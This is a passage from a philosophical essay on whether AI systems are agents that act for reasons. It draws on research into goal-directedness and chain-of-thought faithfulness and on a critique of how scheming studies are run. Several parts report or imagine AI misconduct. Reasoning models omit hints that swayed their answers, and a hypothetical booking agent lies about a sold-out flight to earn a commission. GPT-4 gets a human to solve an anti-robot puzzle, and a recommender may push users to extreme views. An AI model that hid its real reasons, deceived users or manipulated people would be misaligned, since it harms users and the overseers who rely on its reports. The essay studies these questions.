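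If the mouse responds in the first two cases, its movement is a decision. The third case shows that the mouse cares about its position only as a way to get the cheese. Kenton and colleagues give algorithms that, under certain assumptions, identify decisions and goals from the results of such experiments.

Suppose an electrician rewires a heater so that it cools the room. The room is at 18 degrees and the thermostat is set to 20, so the thermostat switches the unit on. The temperature falls to 17, but the thermostat keeps the unit on and the room gets colder still. Nothing that happens will lead the thermostat to reverse its rule, so Kenton and colleagues do not count it as an agent. Their test is stricter than checking whether a system adjusts to obstacles such as an open window, which the thermostat can do. It also requires the system to adapt when the effects of its own actions change.

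The answer changes if we include the people who designed the thermostat. If they had known that the unit would cool the room, they would probably have made a thermostat that switches it on when the room is too warm. Kenton and colleagues therefore count the thermostat together with its creation process as an agent. They also count the training process in reinforcement learning as an agent, because it would have produced a different policy in a different environment. They generally don't count the trained policy as one, because after training it generally won't adapt to a change in what its actions do. Butlin, by contrast, counts the trained system as an agent because of how it learned.

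A thermostat plus its engineers is an agent because the engineers are agents already. Including the creation process is more informative when that process is automatic. Kenton and colleagues discuss a recommender that chooses what to show people by predicting their clicks. Developers worry that such a system might push users towards extreme views, which make their clicks easier to predict. An earlier analysis had judged one design safe because its reward came from a model of the user rather than the user's actual clicks. But if developers build that model from past clicks, a change in how people react to recommendations will change the model, and training will then produce a different recommender. By this test, the system may therefore be influencing its users in a goal-directed way.

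### Scoring a mouse

The causal test gives a yes or a no. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, wanted a matter of degree, and they stay closer to Dennett by asking how well a goal predicts what the system does. They call their measure *maximum entropy goal-directedness*, or MEG. With slightly simplified symbols, the score of a policy *π* with respect to a goal *U* is

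MEG(*π*, *U*) = max over *π′* of E[ Σ ( log *π′*(*d* | *s*) − log(1/*n*) ) ]

Here *s* is what the system can observe before a decision, *d* is the option it takes, and *n* is the number of options. E is the average over what the system with policy *π* does, and Σ sums over its decisions. Each *π′* is a model of how something pursuing *U* might behave. There is one model for every possible level of success, and each is as random as it can be while reaching its level. (Entropy is a measure of randomness, hence the name.) The result is how well the best of these models predicts the system, minus how well random guessing would do.

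Suppose the cheese is equally often on the left and on the right, and the mouse can see where it is. The mouse goes towards the cheese 90% of the time, and so does the best model. The average logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the mouse's choice is 0.9 × ln 0.9 + 0.1 × ln 0.1, or about −0.33. Random guessing gives each choice a probability of one half, and ln 0.5 is about −0.69. The difference is about 0.37 nats, where a nat is the unit of information used with natural logarithms.

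| How often the mouse goes towards the cheese | Score in nats |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0 |
| 80% | 0.19 |
| 90% | 0.37 |
| 99% | 0.64 |
| 100% | 0.69 |

With two options, no system can score more than ln 2, or 0.69, for a single decision. A mouse that goes *away* from the cheese 90% of the time also scores 0.37. MacDermott and colleagues accept this because they want to measure how unlikely the result is to be an accident, and a mouse that avoids cheese so reliably is presumably not moving at random. A thermostat that always switches the unit on in a cold room therefore scores 0.69 for its effect on the temperature both before and after the electrician rewires it, although it chills the room after the rewiring instead of warming it. MacDermott and colleagues also mention a version that gives negative scores to systems that do worse than chance, under which the rewired thermostat would score −0.69.

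Suppose a ball always rolls to the left. If the goal is to reach the cheese, the ball scores 0, because it arrives at the cheese half the time and assuming that it is after cheese does not help us predict it. But if the goal is to end up on the left, the ball scores 0.69, as much as the perfect mouse. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that if we may choose a goal that simply describes what a system does, every predictable system gets the highest score. Their remedy is to measure goals about something other than the system's own actions. This works for the mouse, since the cheese moves around independently of it. It is less clear what to do about the ball, because an agent could well want to be on the left side of the room.

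The causal test gives a better result for the ball. If a conveyor belt on the left carried everything back to the right, the ball would still roll left, but a creature that wanted to be on the left and could learn would stop using the belt.

MacDermott and colleagues tested their measure on policies that were optimal for reaching a target in a simulated grid of 4 by 10 squares, with a cliff along the top edge and a wind that sometimes blows the traveller towards it. When the target was a single square, the score for that goal, summed over the whole journey, was 37.8. It was 21.4 with a target of two squares, 16.8 with three and 18.9 with four. The policies were equally good in each case, but success is weaker evidence that a system is pursuing a goal when more ways of behaving would achieve it. An easy goal therefore gives a low score even to a system that pursues it perfectly.

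They also used an algorithm to search for the goal that best fitted each policy. The scores for these goals stayed between 32 and 36 whatever the size of the target, because the best route led to the nearest target squares and so fitted a narrower goal better than the real one. This illustrates Rajcic and Søgaard's objection to all such measures, that behaviour often fits several goals unless someone lists the candidates in advance. A mouse that runs to a piece of cheese might want that piece, any cheese, or just the protein in it. A tennis player might want to win, or to win by a certain margin.

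Rajcic and Søgaard also object that these measures assume a single agent in an otherwise random world. If two mice race for the same cheese and one moves away from it, the other has to work out whether its rival is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell. Predicting either mouse requires game theory, and the calculations quickly become unmanageable.

MacDermott and colleagues concede that their measure may be impractical for large systems and that it covers only situations in which someone has observed or run the system. They treat the score as evidence about goal-directedness, so a low score may only mean that nobody has measured the right variable. They also criticize the causal test because its result depends on which parts of a model someone labels as changeable mechanisms. For example, Kenton and colleagues' algorithm finds an agent in the mouse's maze only with these labels.

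### Four choices before any measurement

Abel and colleagues think no test can avoid choices of this kind. They argue that we can measure a system's agency only relative to a *frame of reference*, a set of prior commitments. They split the last of the three conditions of minimal agency into having goals and adapting to pursue them, and argue that each of the resulting four conditions depends on a choice.

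- *Individuality.* Somebody has to say where the system ends. The physicist Niels Bohr gave the example of a person holding a stick, which we can treat as part of the person or as part of the surroundings. With a program that learns through a neural network, we could include the whole network or only its last few layers, and which policy is best can depend on where we draw the line.
- *Source of action.* When a wrecking ball knocks over a wall, the movement does not originate in the wall, whereas a bird flaps its own wings. But what counts as the source depends on which causes we put into our model. Kenton and colleagues say the same about their own test. If the modeller leaves out the real decision, the algorithm will label its effects as decisions instead.
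- *Normativity.* We can describe any system as pursuing some goal. A broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees might have the goal of doing exactly that, and a rock might have the goal of convincing everyone that it is a rock. If the reward is zero whatever happens, all behaviour is equally good, so a reward of zero is consistent with anything a system does. We need a further principle, such as simplicity or usefulness, to dismiss the silly goals.
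- *Adaptivity.* A fixed policy gives different outputs for different inputs, so in one sense it adapts. In another sense it never does, since the rule that connects inputs to outputs stays the same.

The last choice matters for the program that ordered 400 chairs. Suppose a supplier redesigns its website so that the button that used to place an order now cancels it. The program reads the cancellation notice and tries another button. Its behavior that morning adapted to a change in what its action does, but the rule that its training left it with did not change, because that rule already covered what to do after a cancellation notice. The answer that Kenton and colleagues' test gives depends on whether we call the behavior or the rule the policy.

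I don't think this makes agency subjective, at least not in the sense that anyone's answer is as good as anyone else's. A passenger sitting still on a train is at rest relative to her seat and moving relative to the track, and both are facts. Similarly, if two people agree to ask about the thermostat alone, without its designers, they can rewire the heater and will get the same result.

The comparison with physics is limited. Physicists have exact rules for converting a speed from one frame to another, while Abel and colleagues acknowledge that they have no precise definition of a frame and no formal proof of their claim. They also leave open how to choose between frames, though they suggest that one might follow Dennett's stance and choose the frame that predicts or explains best. Rajcic and Søgaard go further and conclude that a measure of goal-directedness reflects only how well a model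 fits a system and cannot be objective.

Abel and colleagues call the choice of a frame "arbitrary", which seems too strong. Several boundaries may be reasonable without being equally good for a given purpose. An engineer who wants to know what will happen in the cold room should consider the thermostat alone, while a company deciding what its next training run might produce should include the training. For some systems, such as a bacterium that builds its own membrane, the boundary may not be up to us. Abel and colleagues claim only that *nearly* all agents allow several boundaries, but they do not explain why a boundary chosen by an observer should count as much as one the bacterium builds itself.

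### Do language models try?

MacDermott and colleagues say that their measure would tell us little about a language model if the goal concerned only the text it writes. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, avoid the difficulty by giving a model a goal and asking how much of its ability it uses to reach it. A system that fails because a task is too hard can then still count as fully goal-directed. Their score is

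GD = (actual result − random result) / (best result within its abilities − random result)

In one task, a model has to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. The blocks are between 5 and 10 centimetres high, and the model can measure each one any number of times, but the readings are noisy. A random pair of blocks is 15 centimetres high on average. Suppose a model measures well enough to build towers averaging 17 centimetres, but its towers average only 16.5. Its score is 1.5 / 2, or 0.75, because its towers are 1.5 centimetres taller than the random average when they could have been 2 centimetres taller.

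To find out what a model could achieve, Everitt and colleagues gave it the parts of the task separately. They asked it to estimate the height of one block and recorded its errors. Then they simulated 10,000 attempts in which a builder made errors of that size but always picked the two blocks that looked tallest. Other tasks required the model to divide the blocks into two towers of nearly equal height, to build them while some of its moves went wrong at random, or to do everything at once. The team tested eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind in March and April 2025, with three, four and five blocks and 30 runs for each setting.

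Most of the models did not fully use their abilities. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest. All the models took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured five blocks once each, wrote that it should probably measure them several times, then went ahead without doing so and built towers that were not the best possible. Telling a model to "really go for it" helped somewhat, and telling it that its answer didn't matter made it do worse. The models ranked in roughly the same order on every task, which suggests that the score reflects something fairly stable about each model.

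When Everitt and colleagues led the Gemini models through the parts one by one in a single conversation, the models generally did better than on the whole task, so losing track in long conversations is not the full explanation. A stronger objection is that developers often train models to keep their answers short and finish promptly, so a model that measures each block once may be pursuing that aim very effectively. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that they measure only how far a model pursues the goal in its instructions. They also left out the "thinking" models of the time, which kept inventing the results of their own actions, so the scores are a poor guide to later systems.

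*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examines a language model's internal representations as well as its behaviour. The model, GPT-OSS-20B, had to find its way through grids ranging from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15 squares, with varying numbers of walls. It chose the best move less often in larger grids and in grids with more walls. Rotating or reflecting a grid, or swapping its start and finish, made no significant difference, so the model was not relying on accidental features of the layout.

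The researchers then added a key. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key, opened the door and reached the goal in all 100 runs. Without the door, the key had no use, but the model still picked it up in 17% of runs, and three quarters of its wrong moves were towards the key. In a third set of grids, two equally short routes led to the goal and one had a useless key on it. The model reached the goal in 71.4% of runs with the key there and 75.5% without it. The first result is consistent with the model fetching keys as a means to an end. The other two suggest that it also tends to go towards keys whether or not they are useful, perhaps because keys usually matter in the games and puzzles described in its training data.

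Arghal and colleagues also trained small programs, called probes, to read the model's internal activity. They recovered a rough map of the grid, including the approximate positions of the model and the goal, and found that the model's moves broadly agreed with this map. Such a map helps explain why a model heads for the wrong square. We can't tell from behaviour alone whether the model lacks the goal or has the goal but is mistaken about where to find it.

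Rajcic and Søgaard had less success when they looked for the goals rather than a map of where a goal is located. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, and used another program to predict from a network's internal settings which task it had learned. The program did no better than chance. They conclude that many different arrangements can serve the same goal, so those arrangements may share no common sign of it. The two results are compatible, because a map of a goal's location is not itself a goal. It is also doubtful how much anyone can infer about a large language model from such small networks.

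### What the tests leave out

These experiments all measure different aspects of goal-directed agency. Kenton and colleagues test whether behaviour depends on its consequences, MacDermott and colleagues measure how well a goal predicts behaviour, and Everitt and colleagues measure how much effort a system puts into a given goal. Arghal and colleagues add some evidence about how a model represents its surroundings. The tests all assume agency in the sense-and-act sense, since each starts with something that receives input and produces output. For the broad causal sense, Latour's comparison of what happens with and without the thing is a sufficient test. None of these tests examines whether a system can assess and revise its own aims, as reflective agency requires.

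If realists about beliefs and desires are right, the intentional stance can show only when it is convenient to mention them, not whether a system has them. The causal test also doesn't show that a system acts for a reason in Davidson's sense. In his example, a climber wants to be rid of the weight of the man he is holding, and this wish unnerves him so much that he loses his grip. If he had known that loosening his grip would not free him of the weight, the thought would not have unnerved him and he would have held on. His grip therefore depends on what he believes loosening it would achieve, which is the kind of dependence that Kenton and colleagues look for, but he does not let go intentionally. Davidson could not say how a reason must cause an action for the action to be intentional, so it is unsurprising that nobody has built a test for this.

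Wilson, Albarracin and colleagues (2026), in *Active Inference*, claim to come closer. Drawing on Davidson, they define agency as action that follows rationally from beliefs and desires and is causally explained by them. Their example is a simulated creature in a T-shaped maze, where it can find cheese or get a shock. The program has estimates of its situation, which they call its beliefs, and built-in preferences about what it will observe, which they call its desires. It selects actions that are likely, according to its estimates, to satisfy the preferences or reduce its uncertainty. Anyone inspecting the program can trace an action back to the estimates and preferences that produced it.

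But Wilson and colleagues rank versions of the program from zero to high agency by their empowerment, in this case how much control the program's actions give it over what it expects to observe. This measure is closer to the sense-and-act definition of agency than to Davidson's, since a system could have a great deal of control and no desires. The tracing is more relevant, but it relies on parts that the designers have already labelled as beliefs and desires. The purchasing program has no such labels, so an engineer would first have to find out which of its inner states, if any, are beliefs and desires.

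## Do today's AI systems act for reasons?

A woman asks an AI agent, in the product sense, to book the cheapest flight from Montreal to Lisbon that lands before noon on Tuesday. The agent consists of a language model, a web browser, and a short script that passes text between them. It finds a $480 flight that lands at 2 p.m. and a $610 flight that lands at 9 a.m. The model writes in its working notes that the cheaper flight lands too late, then buys the other ticket. If the woman asks why she paid $610, it replies that she wanted to arrive before noon.

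A human travel agent who gave this answer would normally be giving the reason for which he acted. On Davidson's account, the same is true of the program only if

1. it has a pro attitude towards bookings of a certain kind,
2. it believes that this booking is of that kind,
3. the attitude and the belief cause the booking, and
4. they cause it in the right way.

In *Interrogating artificial agency*, Wong separates two questions that are easy to confuse: whether a behaviour is an action, and whether the system is an agent. Philosophers have mostly discussed the first because they were writing about healthy adults, whose agency nobody doubts. Wong thinks that with AI we have to start by asking whether the system is an agent, but adds that we can't answer that without some idea of what its actions would be. The booking is a convenient candidate because Davidson's conditions concern inner states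 and causes, and engineers can look for both.

### Does the program want anything?

The instruction records what the woman wants, as a shopping list would, but it is not itself a pro attitude of the program's. For the program to have one, something in it would need to incline it towards bookings that meet her request, and keep doing so when circumstances change. Davidson requires little more than this, since he counts even a passing whim as a pro attitude.

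Developers try to give their models inclinations of this kind. In May 2025 Anthropic released a welfare assessment of its Claude 4 models. Eleos AI, run by the philosophers Rob Long and Pat Butlin, carried out part of it. Across several kinds of experiment, Claude avoided activities that could contribute to real harm and preferred creative, helpful and philosophical conversations, according to an overview reprinted by the philosophy news site Daily Nous (2025). This is evidence of a stable disposition. But Anthropic had trained the models to be helpful and harmless, and a sceptic will say that a model can be disposed to choose helpful tasks without wanting to help.

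Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, observe that nearly every theory explains beliefs and desires by some combination of inner representations and dispositions to act. They think the crucial question about desire is whether a chatbot's outputs are stable enough for "it is promoting a goal" to be the best explanation of them. They find the behaviour of language models in games suggestive but the evidence as a whole inconclusive. One could test the program that books the flight by rewording the request, listing the flights in a different order or putting an advertisement on the page. An aim is a reasonable explanation if the program still buys the morning ticket every time, but if its choice changes with the wording, it may not have one.

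Ashton and Franklin (2022), in *Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality*, require less for intention. They start from the legal philosopher Antony Duff's definition, on which someone acts with the intention of bringing about a result if he wants the result, believes that the act might bring it about, and acts because of that belief. Because the definition doesn't mention planning, they think that even a system that just looks up a learned response to each situation might have intentions, and they suggest that its reward function can play the part of a desire. But a system may never receive a reward again after training, so its desire, if it has one, would have to lie in whatever training left behind.

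### Does it believe that the flight lands at nine?

The evidence on belief is stronger. Goldstein and Levinstein's main example is an experiment with the board game Othello. Li and colleagues trained a small language model on lists of moves written as letters and numbers, without telling it the rules or showing it a board, and it learned to produce mostly legal moves. They trained probes to read from the model's internal activity whether each of the 64 squares was black, white or empty, and the probes were wrong 1.7% of the time.

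A probe can find information that the model doesn't use. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, therefore put more weight on experiments in which researchers change the model's inner state and observe the effect. For instance, when researchers erased information about singular and plural from a model's activity, the model became worse at matching verbs to subjects. Engineers could in principle do the same with the flight by looking for the state that carries the arrival time, changing it from 9 a.m. to 3 p.m., and checking whether the program now rejects the ticket.

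Millière and Buckner use the term "redescription fallacy" for the common objection that nothing inside a language model can amount to belief because the model only predicts the next word. The task on which a system learned doesn't fully describe what the system does, just as human beings do more than leave descendants even though evolution selected them for that. The objection also leaves out the later training that shapes models for other purposes.

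Davidson held the stricter view that a creature has beliefs only if it has language and can recognise that it was mistaken. Suppose the program opens the booking page, finds that the flight lands at nine in the evening, writes "I was wrong about the arrival time" and searches again. No dog can do this, and it looks like the surprise at being mistaken that Davidson had in mind. But the sentence is evidence of a thought only if the program means something by it. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (Hattiangadi and Schoubye, 2025) argues that it doesn't, because a model's words have literal meaning only if certain kinds of intention lie behind them, and language models can't plausibly have those intentions.

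Together, these arguments form a circle. Davidson holds that belief requires language, and Hattiangadi and Schoubye hold that meaningful output requires intentions. Someone who thinks a program has neither meaningful language nor beliefs and intentions can use the lack of one to explain away evidence for the other. Experiments on a model's inner states are valuable partly because they do not depend on taking the program's words at face value.

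### What an interpreter would say

One way out of the circle is *interpretationism*, the view that a system has beliefs and desires if and only if the hypothesis that it has them explains its behaviour well. This view is a close relative of Dennett's intentional stance. Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman apply it to chatbots in *What Does ChatGPT Want?*, and the result depends heavily on which hypotheses one compares. One could suppose that the booking program wants to produce likely text, or that it wants to get the woman to Lisbon before noon as cheaply as possible. The second hypothesis implies that the program will look for another flight if the airline moves the arrival to one o'clock. The first gives no such prediction unless one already knows what text is likely.

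Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, give a further argument for taking interpretationism seriously. They first defend the view that a language model resembles a library or a photocopier, which passes on what people have written. Even a new sentence might inherit its meaning from human text. New names for new things are harder for this view to explain. Suppose the program keeps running into the same fault on an airline's website, calls it "the ghost seat" in its notes and goes on using the name. No human has used the phrase for this fault, so it is hard to see whose reference the program could have borrowed. The reference can be explained if the program intends to refer to the fault, and an interpretationist can say that it does. Lederman and Mahowald stress that interpretationism requires neither consciousness nor any particular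 inner mechanism, and that it allows very simple creatures to have attitudes.

Hattiangadi rejected this way of thinking at the Montreal symposium in May 2026. According to Facal, she said that current language models are not agents in any meaningful sense, because they are statistical systems that reproduce patterns in linguistic data and have no beliefs, desires or intentions. She added that making them more intelligent would not automatically make them agents. Her warning about behaviour is fair, since a system can behave like an agent without being one, just as an actor can play a doctor convincingly without medical training. Her argument that the models are statistical is weaker, because a statistical system can still contain states that track arrival times and guide what it buys, so the description does not by itself rule out beliefs.

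Davidson thought that an ideally informed interpreter could learn all there is to know about what someone believes, but he also held that reasons are causes. If reasons are causes, an interpretation that fits everything a program has done may still assign it the wrong reason.

### Did the reason cause the booking?

Perhaps airlines pay to have their flights listed first, and the model tends to pick the first option. The program would then resemble the man who wants to lose weight but goes to the gym only to be around other people. It would have the reason recorded in its notes, but it would have bought the ticket because the flight was listed first.

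In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested how often a model's written reasoning leaves out something that affected its answer. They studied Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1, which both write out their reasoning before they answer. They gave each model multiple-choice questions, first without a hint and then with one, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured answer A. When the hint led a model to switch to the suggested answer, they checked whether its reasoning mentioned the hint. On average over six kinds of hint, Claude's reasoning mentioned it 25% of the time and R1's 39%. In another experiment, they trained a model in six settings that rewarded following a hint to a wrong answer. The model learned to follow the hint on more than 99% of the questions, but in five of the settings its reasoning mentioned doing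 so less than 2% of the time.

The two versions of a question differed only in the hint, so Chen and colleagues had good evidence that the hint affected the models' answers. A model's account of its reasoning can therefore omit an important cause, and the woman should not rely on the program's notes to learn whether an advertisement influenced it. But the results do not show that the models answered for no reason, since trusting a professor is a fairly good reason. They also do not show that the steps a model wrote down had no effect. Much newer models have replaced both of the models tested, so the percentages are no guide to current systems.

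Researchers can test whether a model's written reasoning affects its answer by altering the reasoning. In 2023, Tamera Lanham and colleagues cut a model's reasoning short or inserted a mistake, then checked whether the final answer changed. It changed often on some tasks and hardly at all on others. If someone changed the arrival time in the booking program's notes and the program then dropped the flight, the note would have been one of the causes of what it did.

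Some causes of a model's answer never appear in what it writes. In the 2025 paper *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced activity inside Claude 3.5 Haiku as it correctly added 36 and 59. When asked how it got the answer, the model described the method taught in school, adding 6 and 9 and carrying the 1. Inside the model, however, one pathway had estimated the sum while another worked out its last digit. The method it described would have justified the answer, but the model hadn't used it.

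The same team found evidence of planning. They gave the model the first line of a couplet, which ended in "grab it". Before the model began the second line, a state representing the word "rabbit" was already active, and the line ended in "rabbit". When the researchers suppressed that state, the line ended in "habit" instead. When they put in a state for "green", the model wrote a line that led up to "green". The planned word therefore affected the words that came before it. This is close to what Davidson's account requires, which is an inner state that is directed at an outcome and causes the steps towards it, although completing a rhyme is a much smaller goal than travelling to Lisbon.

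In 2026 some researchers began to describe such findings in terms of agency. Steinmetz Yalon and three co-authors (2026) report in *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models* that their results support the existence of both. If inner states of the right sort guide what a model does, that helps to show that it meets Davidson's second and third conditions. But calling these states "beliefs" is partly a choice the researchers made before they began measuring. Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, argue that attempts to match a model's inner states directly with beliefs, desires and intentions are too fragile, and that researchers should ground such attempts in behaviour. An engineer who labelled a state "wants to arrive early" would still have to show that this state makes the program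 reject late flights on sites the program has never visited.

Human beings don't always know why they act either. In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described an experiment in which shoppers judged which of four identical pairs of stockings was best. They chose the pair furthest to the right far more often than the one furthest to the left. None gave position as a reason, and nearly all denied that it could have mattered. We do not conclude that shoppers never act for reasons. Jeff Sebo's warning at the symposium against stricter standards for AI applies here, because a program whose notes omit the effect of an advertisement is in the same position as the shoppers. It would be different if what a system wrote about its reasons had no connection with its behaviour, but the existing experiments do not show that.

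### In the right way

Suppose the script connecting the model to the browser is badly written and buys whatever flight is on the screen as soon as the word "book" appears in the model's notes. The model writes that it should check the baggage rules and then book the morning flight, and the script immediately buys the ticket. The program's aim and its belief about the flight led to the purchase, and the purchase served the aim, but it seems wrong to say that the program intentionally bought the ticket at that moment. The case resembles Davidson's example of the climber who lost his grip through nerves.

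It is unclear whether the causal chain went wrong inside the agent or outside it. If the script is part of the agent, it is like the climber's nerves. If the agent is only the model, the script is more like the wild pigs that trampled the gunman's enemy. The remedies philosophers have proposed work about as well here as they do for people. In a normal run, the model sends the browser a command naming a particular flight, so a different decision would lead to a different purchase. The model can also read the confirmation page and cancel a mistake, which is some evidence of the guidance that Frankfurt thought essential to action. In the faulty run, the script would have bought the ticket even if the model had written that it should not book the flight.

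A language model's choices can depend partly on chance, which may not be true of people's. The model assigns a probability to each possible next word, and the software usually picks one at random according to these probabilities. If the words leading to the morning flight have a probability of 80% and those leading to the afternoon flight 20%, a random draw determines which flight the program buys. The program's reasons can still have helped cause the purchase, because a cause can make its effect likely without guaranteeing it. If the draw produces the afternoon flight just after the model has noted that it lands too late, we should probably call the purchase a slip.

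*Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, a 2026 conference paper, argues that a model's outputs are about things only in a derived sense, and that the model does not own them as commitments. By contrast, when a travel agent books the wrong flight, the client expects him to apologise and put it right, because the booking was the agent's. The paper is mainly about moral responsibility, which may well require this kind of ownership. But Davidson's conditions for acting for a reason do not require it. In his example, a man who drinks a can of paint on a whim meets them whether or not he stands by what he did.

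### Someone else's goal

*Artificial Intelligence (AI) and the Relationship between Agency, Autonomy, and Moral Patiency* (Formosa, Hipólito and Montefiore, 2025) argues that current AI systems lack even basic agency, because they optimise objectives that their designers set in advance, whereas a bacterium adjusts to its surroundings in order to survive. Two speakers in Montreal made similar arguments. Hugo Cossette-Lefebvre said that AI agents interact and adapt, but that their goals come from outside. One of his examples was a well-known test in which GPT-4 got a human worker to solve a puzzle meant to keep out robots. He did not think that such sophisticated behaviour settles whether AI systems have agency. Marion Korosec-Serfaty used Aristotle's distinction between natural things, which have a source of purpose within them, and artefacts, which get their purposes from their makers.

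Davidson's conditions don't depend on where a pro attitude came from. A human travel agent did not choose Lisbon either. He has further motives for doing what his client asks, such as his salary, and unlike the program, he could resign. But when he picks the morning flight because the client wants to arrive before noon, he is acting for that reason, even though the trip wasn't his idea.

Formosa and colleagues' second argument is more demanding. It requires a fully autonomous agent to act on values that are its own, to have skills such as the ability to reflect critically on those values, and to have a decent range of options. To illustrate a lack of options, they borrow Joseph Raz's example of a man stuck in a pit, who can choose only whether to drink his drop of water now or later. In their view, AI systems resemble people who have grown up under severe oppression, because training imposes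 values on them that they can't critically revise.

The comparison seems to support the other side as much as theirs. A woman whose upbringing has taught her that she exists to serve her husband may not be autonomous, but when she starts dinner early because he will be hungry, she acts for a reason. If AI systems are like her, they lack reflective agency but might still have intentional agency. Sebo's warning applies to this argument too.

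van Lier, in *Understanding Large Language Models through the Lens of Artificial Agency*, suggests a different way to divide the credit. She argues that a chatbot and its user produce a text together, and that the agent is the pair of them, with the human supervising. One could describe the booking in the same way. The woman has the pro attitude, the program has the belief about the arrival time, and the primary reason is spread over both. This fits a chatbot that waits for a prompt before every reply. It fits less well when the woman goes to bed and the program spends the night comparing routes, finds that her flight has sold out and buys another. By then something in the program has to keep the search directed at her goal.

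The case that such a program acts for reasons is therefore respectable but uneven. Researchers have good evidence that models contain states that carry information and affect what they do. They have weaker evidence that models have stable wants, and very little that models can assess those wants and give them up. This would put the booking program near the forward-searching learners that Butlin credits with a simple way of acting for reasons. Barandiaran would still object that nothing is at stake for the program.

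### Talking about scheming

The choice of words matters most in research on *scheming*, where an AI system secretly pursues aims that its developers would reject. In July 2025, Christopher Summerfield and colleagues, several of them at the UK's AI Security Institute, urged researchers to use mental terms more carefully. Their paper, *Lessons from a Chimp*, compares research on scheming with attempts to teach apes sign language in the 1960s and 1970s. Enthusiasts gave great weight to anecdotes, such as the chimpanzee Washoe signing "water" and "bird" when she saw a swan. The psychologist Herbert Terrace later studied recordings of his own chimpanzee, Nim, and concluded that many of Nim's signs copied what his teachers had just signed. Summerfield and colleagues see some of the same faults in work on scheming, including reliance on anecdotes, missing control conditions, and descriptions that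 credit models with more of a mind than the results justify.

Suppose the booking program earns a commission on expensive tickets, and it falsely tells the woman that the $480 flight has sold out. A researcher might report that the program lied to get the commission. Summerfield and colleagues would ask whether it had misread the page, and how often it makes the same mistake when it has no commission to earn.

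The best reply is that the word "lied" is useful because it suggests how to test whether the program did lie. If it lied for the commission, it should stop when the commission is removed, and perhaps also when it learns that the woman can check the airline's website herself. If it misread the page, neither change should matter. Wilder, in *Do LLMs have beliefs*, defends mental terms on roughly this ground, arguing that reasoning about a model's beliefs, desires and intentions is worthwhile if it helps us predict what the model will do. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) adds that our everyday practice of attributing beliefs and desires gives some reason, though not a conclusive one, to attribute them to language models, provided we understand these states in an undemanding way. It recommends more caution about consciousness.

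Human psychology has similar problems. Jessica (2026), in *A decision theorist walks into a seminar*, a post on a statistics blog, describes a talk about how language models make medical decisions. When an audience member objected to the word "beliefs", the speaker replied that it isn't clear what people's beliefs are either, or whether they are consistent. That is a good answer to someone who wants to ban the word, but it doesn't address the request for control conditions, which psychologists also have to meet.

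Describing AI systems in mental terms can also do harm outside research. Hattiangadi told the symposium that she worried less about AI systems becoming autonomous agents than about people treating them as if they already were, and so trusting them too much. Alexis Morin-Martel had the opposite worry, that "agentic distrust", the suspicion that whoever is writing to you is not a real agent, will grow as chatbots become harder to distinguish from people. People may then think they owe no explanation or apology to a human they suspect of being a chatbot.

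### Agency and moral status

If the program has wants, we may be able to wrong it by frustrating them. Philosophers call a being whose interests count morally for its own sake a *moral patient*. At the symposium, Sebo distinguished minimal, intentional and rational agency, and said they have different moral implications. His minimal agency is close to goal-directed agency and looser than what Barandiaran calls minimal agency, while his rational agency corresponds to reflective agency. Facal reports that Sebo thought minimal agency was enough to describe many kinds of living things, and that he connected moral status and responsibility more closely with intentional and rational agency.

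Robert Long, Sebo and colleagues argued in *Taking AI Welfare Seriously*, a 2024 report, that there is a realistic possibility that some AI systems will soon be moral patients. They described two routes to this conclusion, one through consciousness and the other through "robust agency", roughly the ability to set and pursue goals using states such as beliefs, desires and intentions, perhaps along with reflection or rational assessment. The first premise of the agency route is that robust agency is enough for moral patienthood, even without consciousness. The second is that certain kinds of planning and reasoning are enough for robust agency, and that some AI systems will soon have them. They did not claim to know that either premise is true, but they thought the chance high enough that AI companies should start to prepare.

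The first premise gets some support from the idea that it is good for a being to get what it wants. Goldstein and Levinstein mention that on an important account of harm, a being can be harmed if it has desires that can go unsatisfied, though they add that it may also need consciousness. Many people think it is bad for a man if his friends mock him behind his back, even if he never finds out, because he wanted their respect. So perhaps a frustrated desire can harm someone without affecting his experience.

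Formosa and colleagues reject the premise because they hold that only conscious beings can be moral patients. They think a machine could one day have a limited kind of moral agency, and be able to follow moral requirements, without it being possible for anyone to wrong it. The case of the man with the false friends doesn't refute them, because he is conscious and his wish for respect is tied to how he would feel if he knew. It is much harder to say what would be bad about frustrating a want in something that has never felt anything. This won't persuade someone who thinks satisfying desires is valuable in itself, and it is hard to see what experiment could settle the matter.

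Combining the two premises with interpretationism also creates a problem. On that view, even very simple creatures can have beliefs and desires, so a chess program might want to win. If having wants were enough for moral status, we would owe the program some consideration when we beat it. Anyone who finds this absurd has to require more for moral status than behavior that is well explained by beliefs and desires. The further requirement could be consciousness, the capacity to reflect on one's wants, or wants that are richer and more stable than a chess program's. Evidence that a chatbot has beliefs in the interpretationist sense would then be only weak evidence that it matters morally. Anthropic's finding that Claude prefers some tasks to others bears on whether Claude has wants, but it doesn't settle whether Claude is worse off when those wants aren't satisfied.

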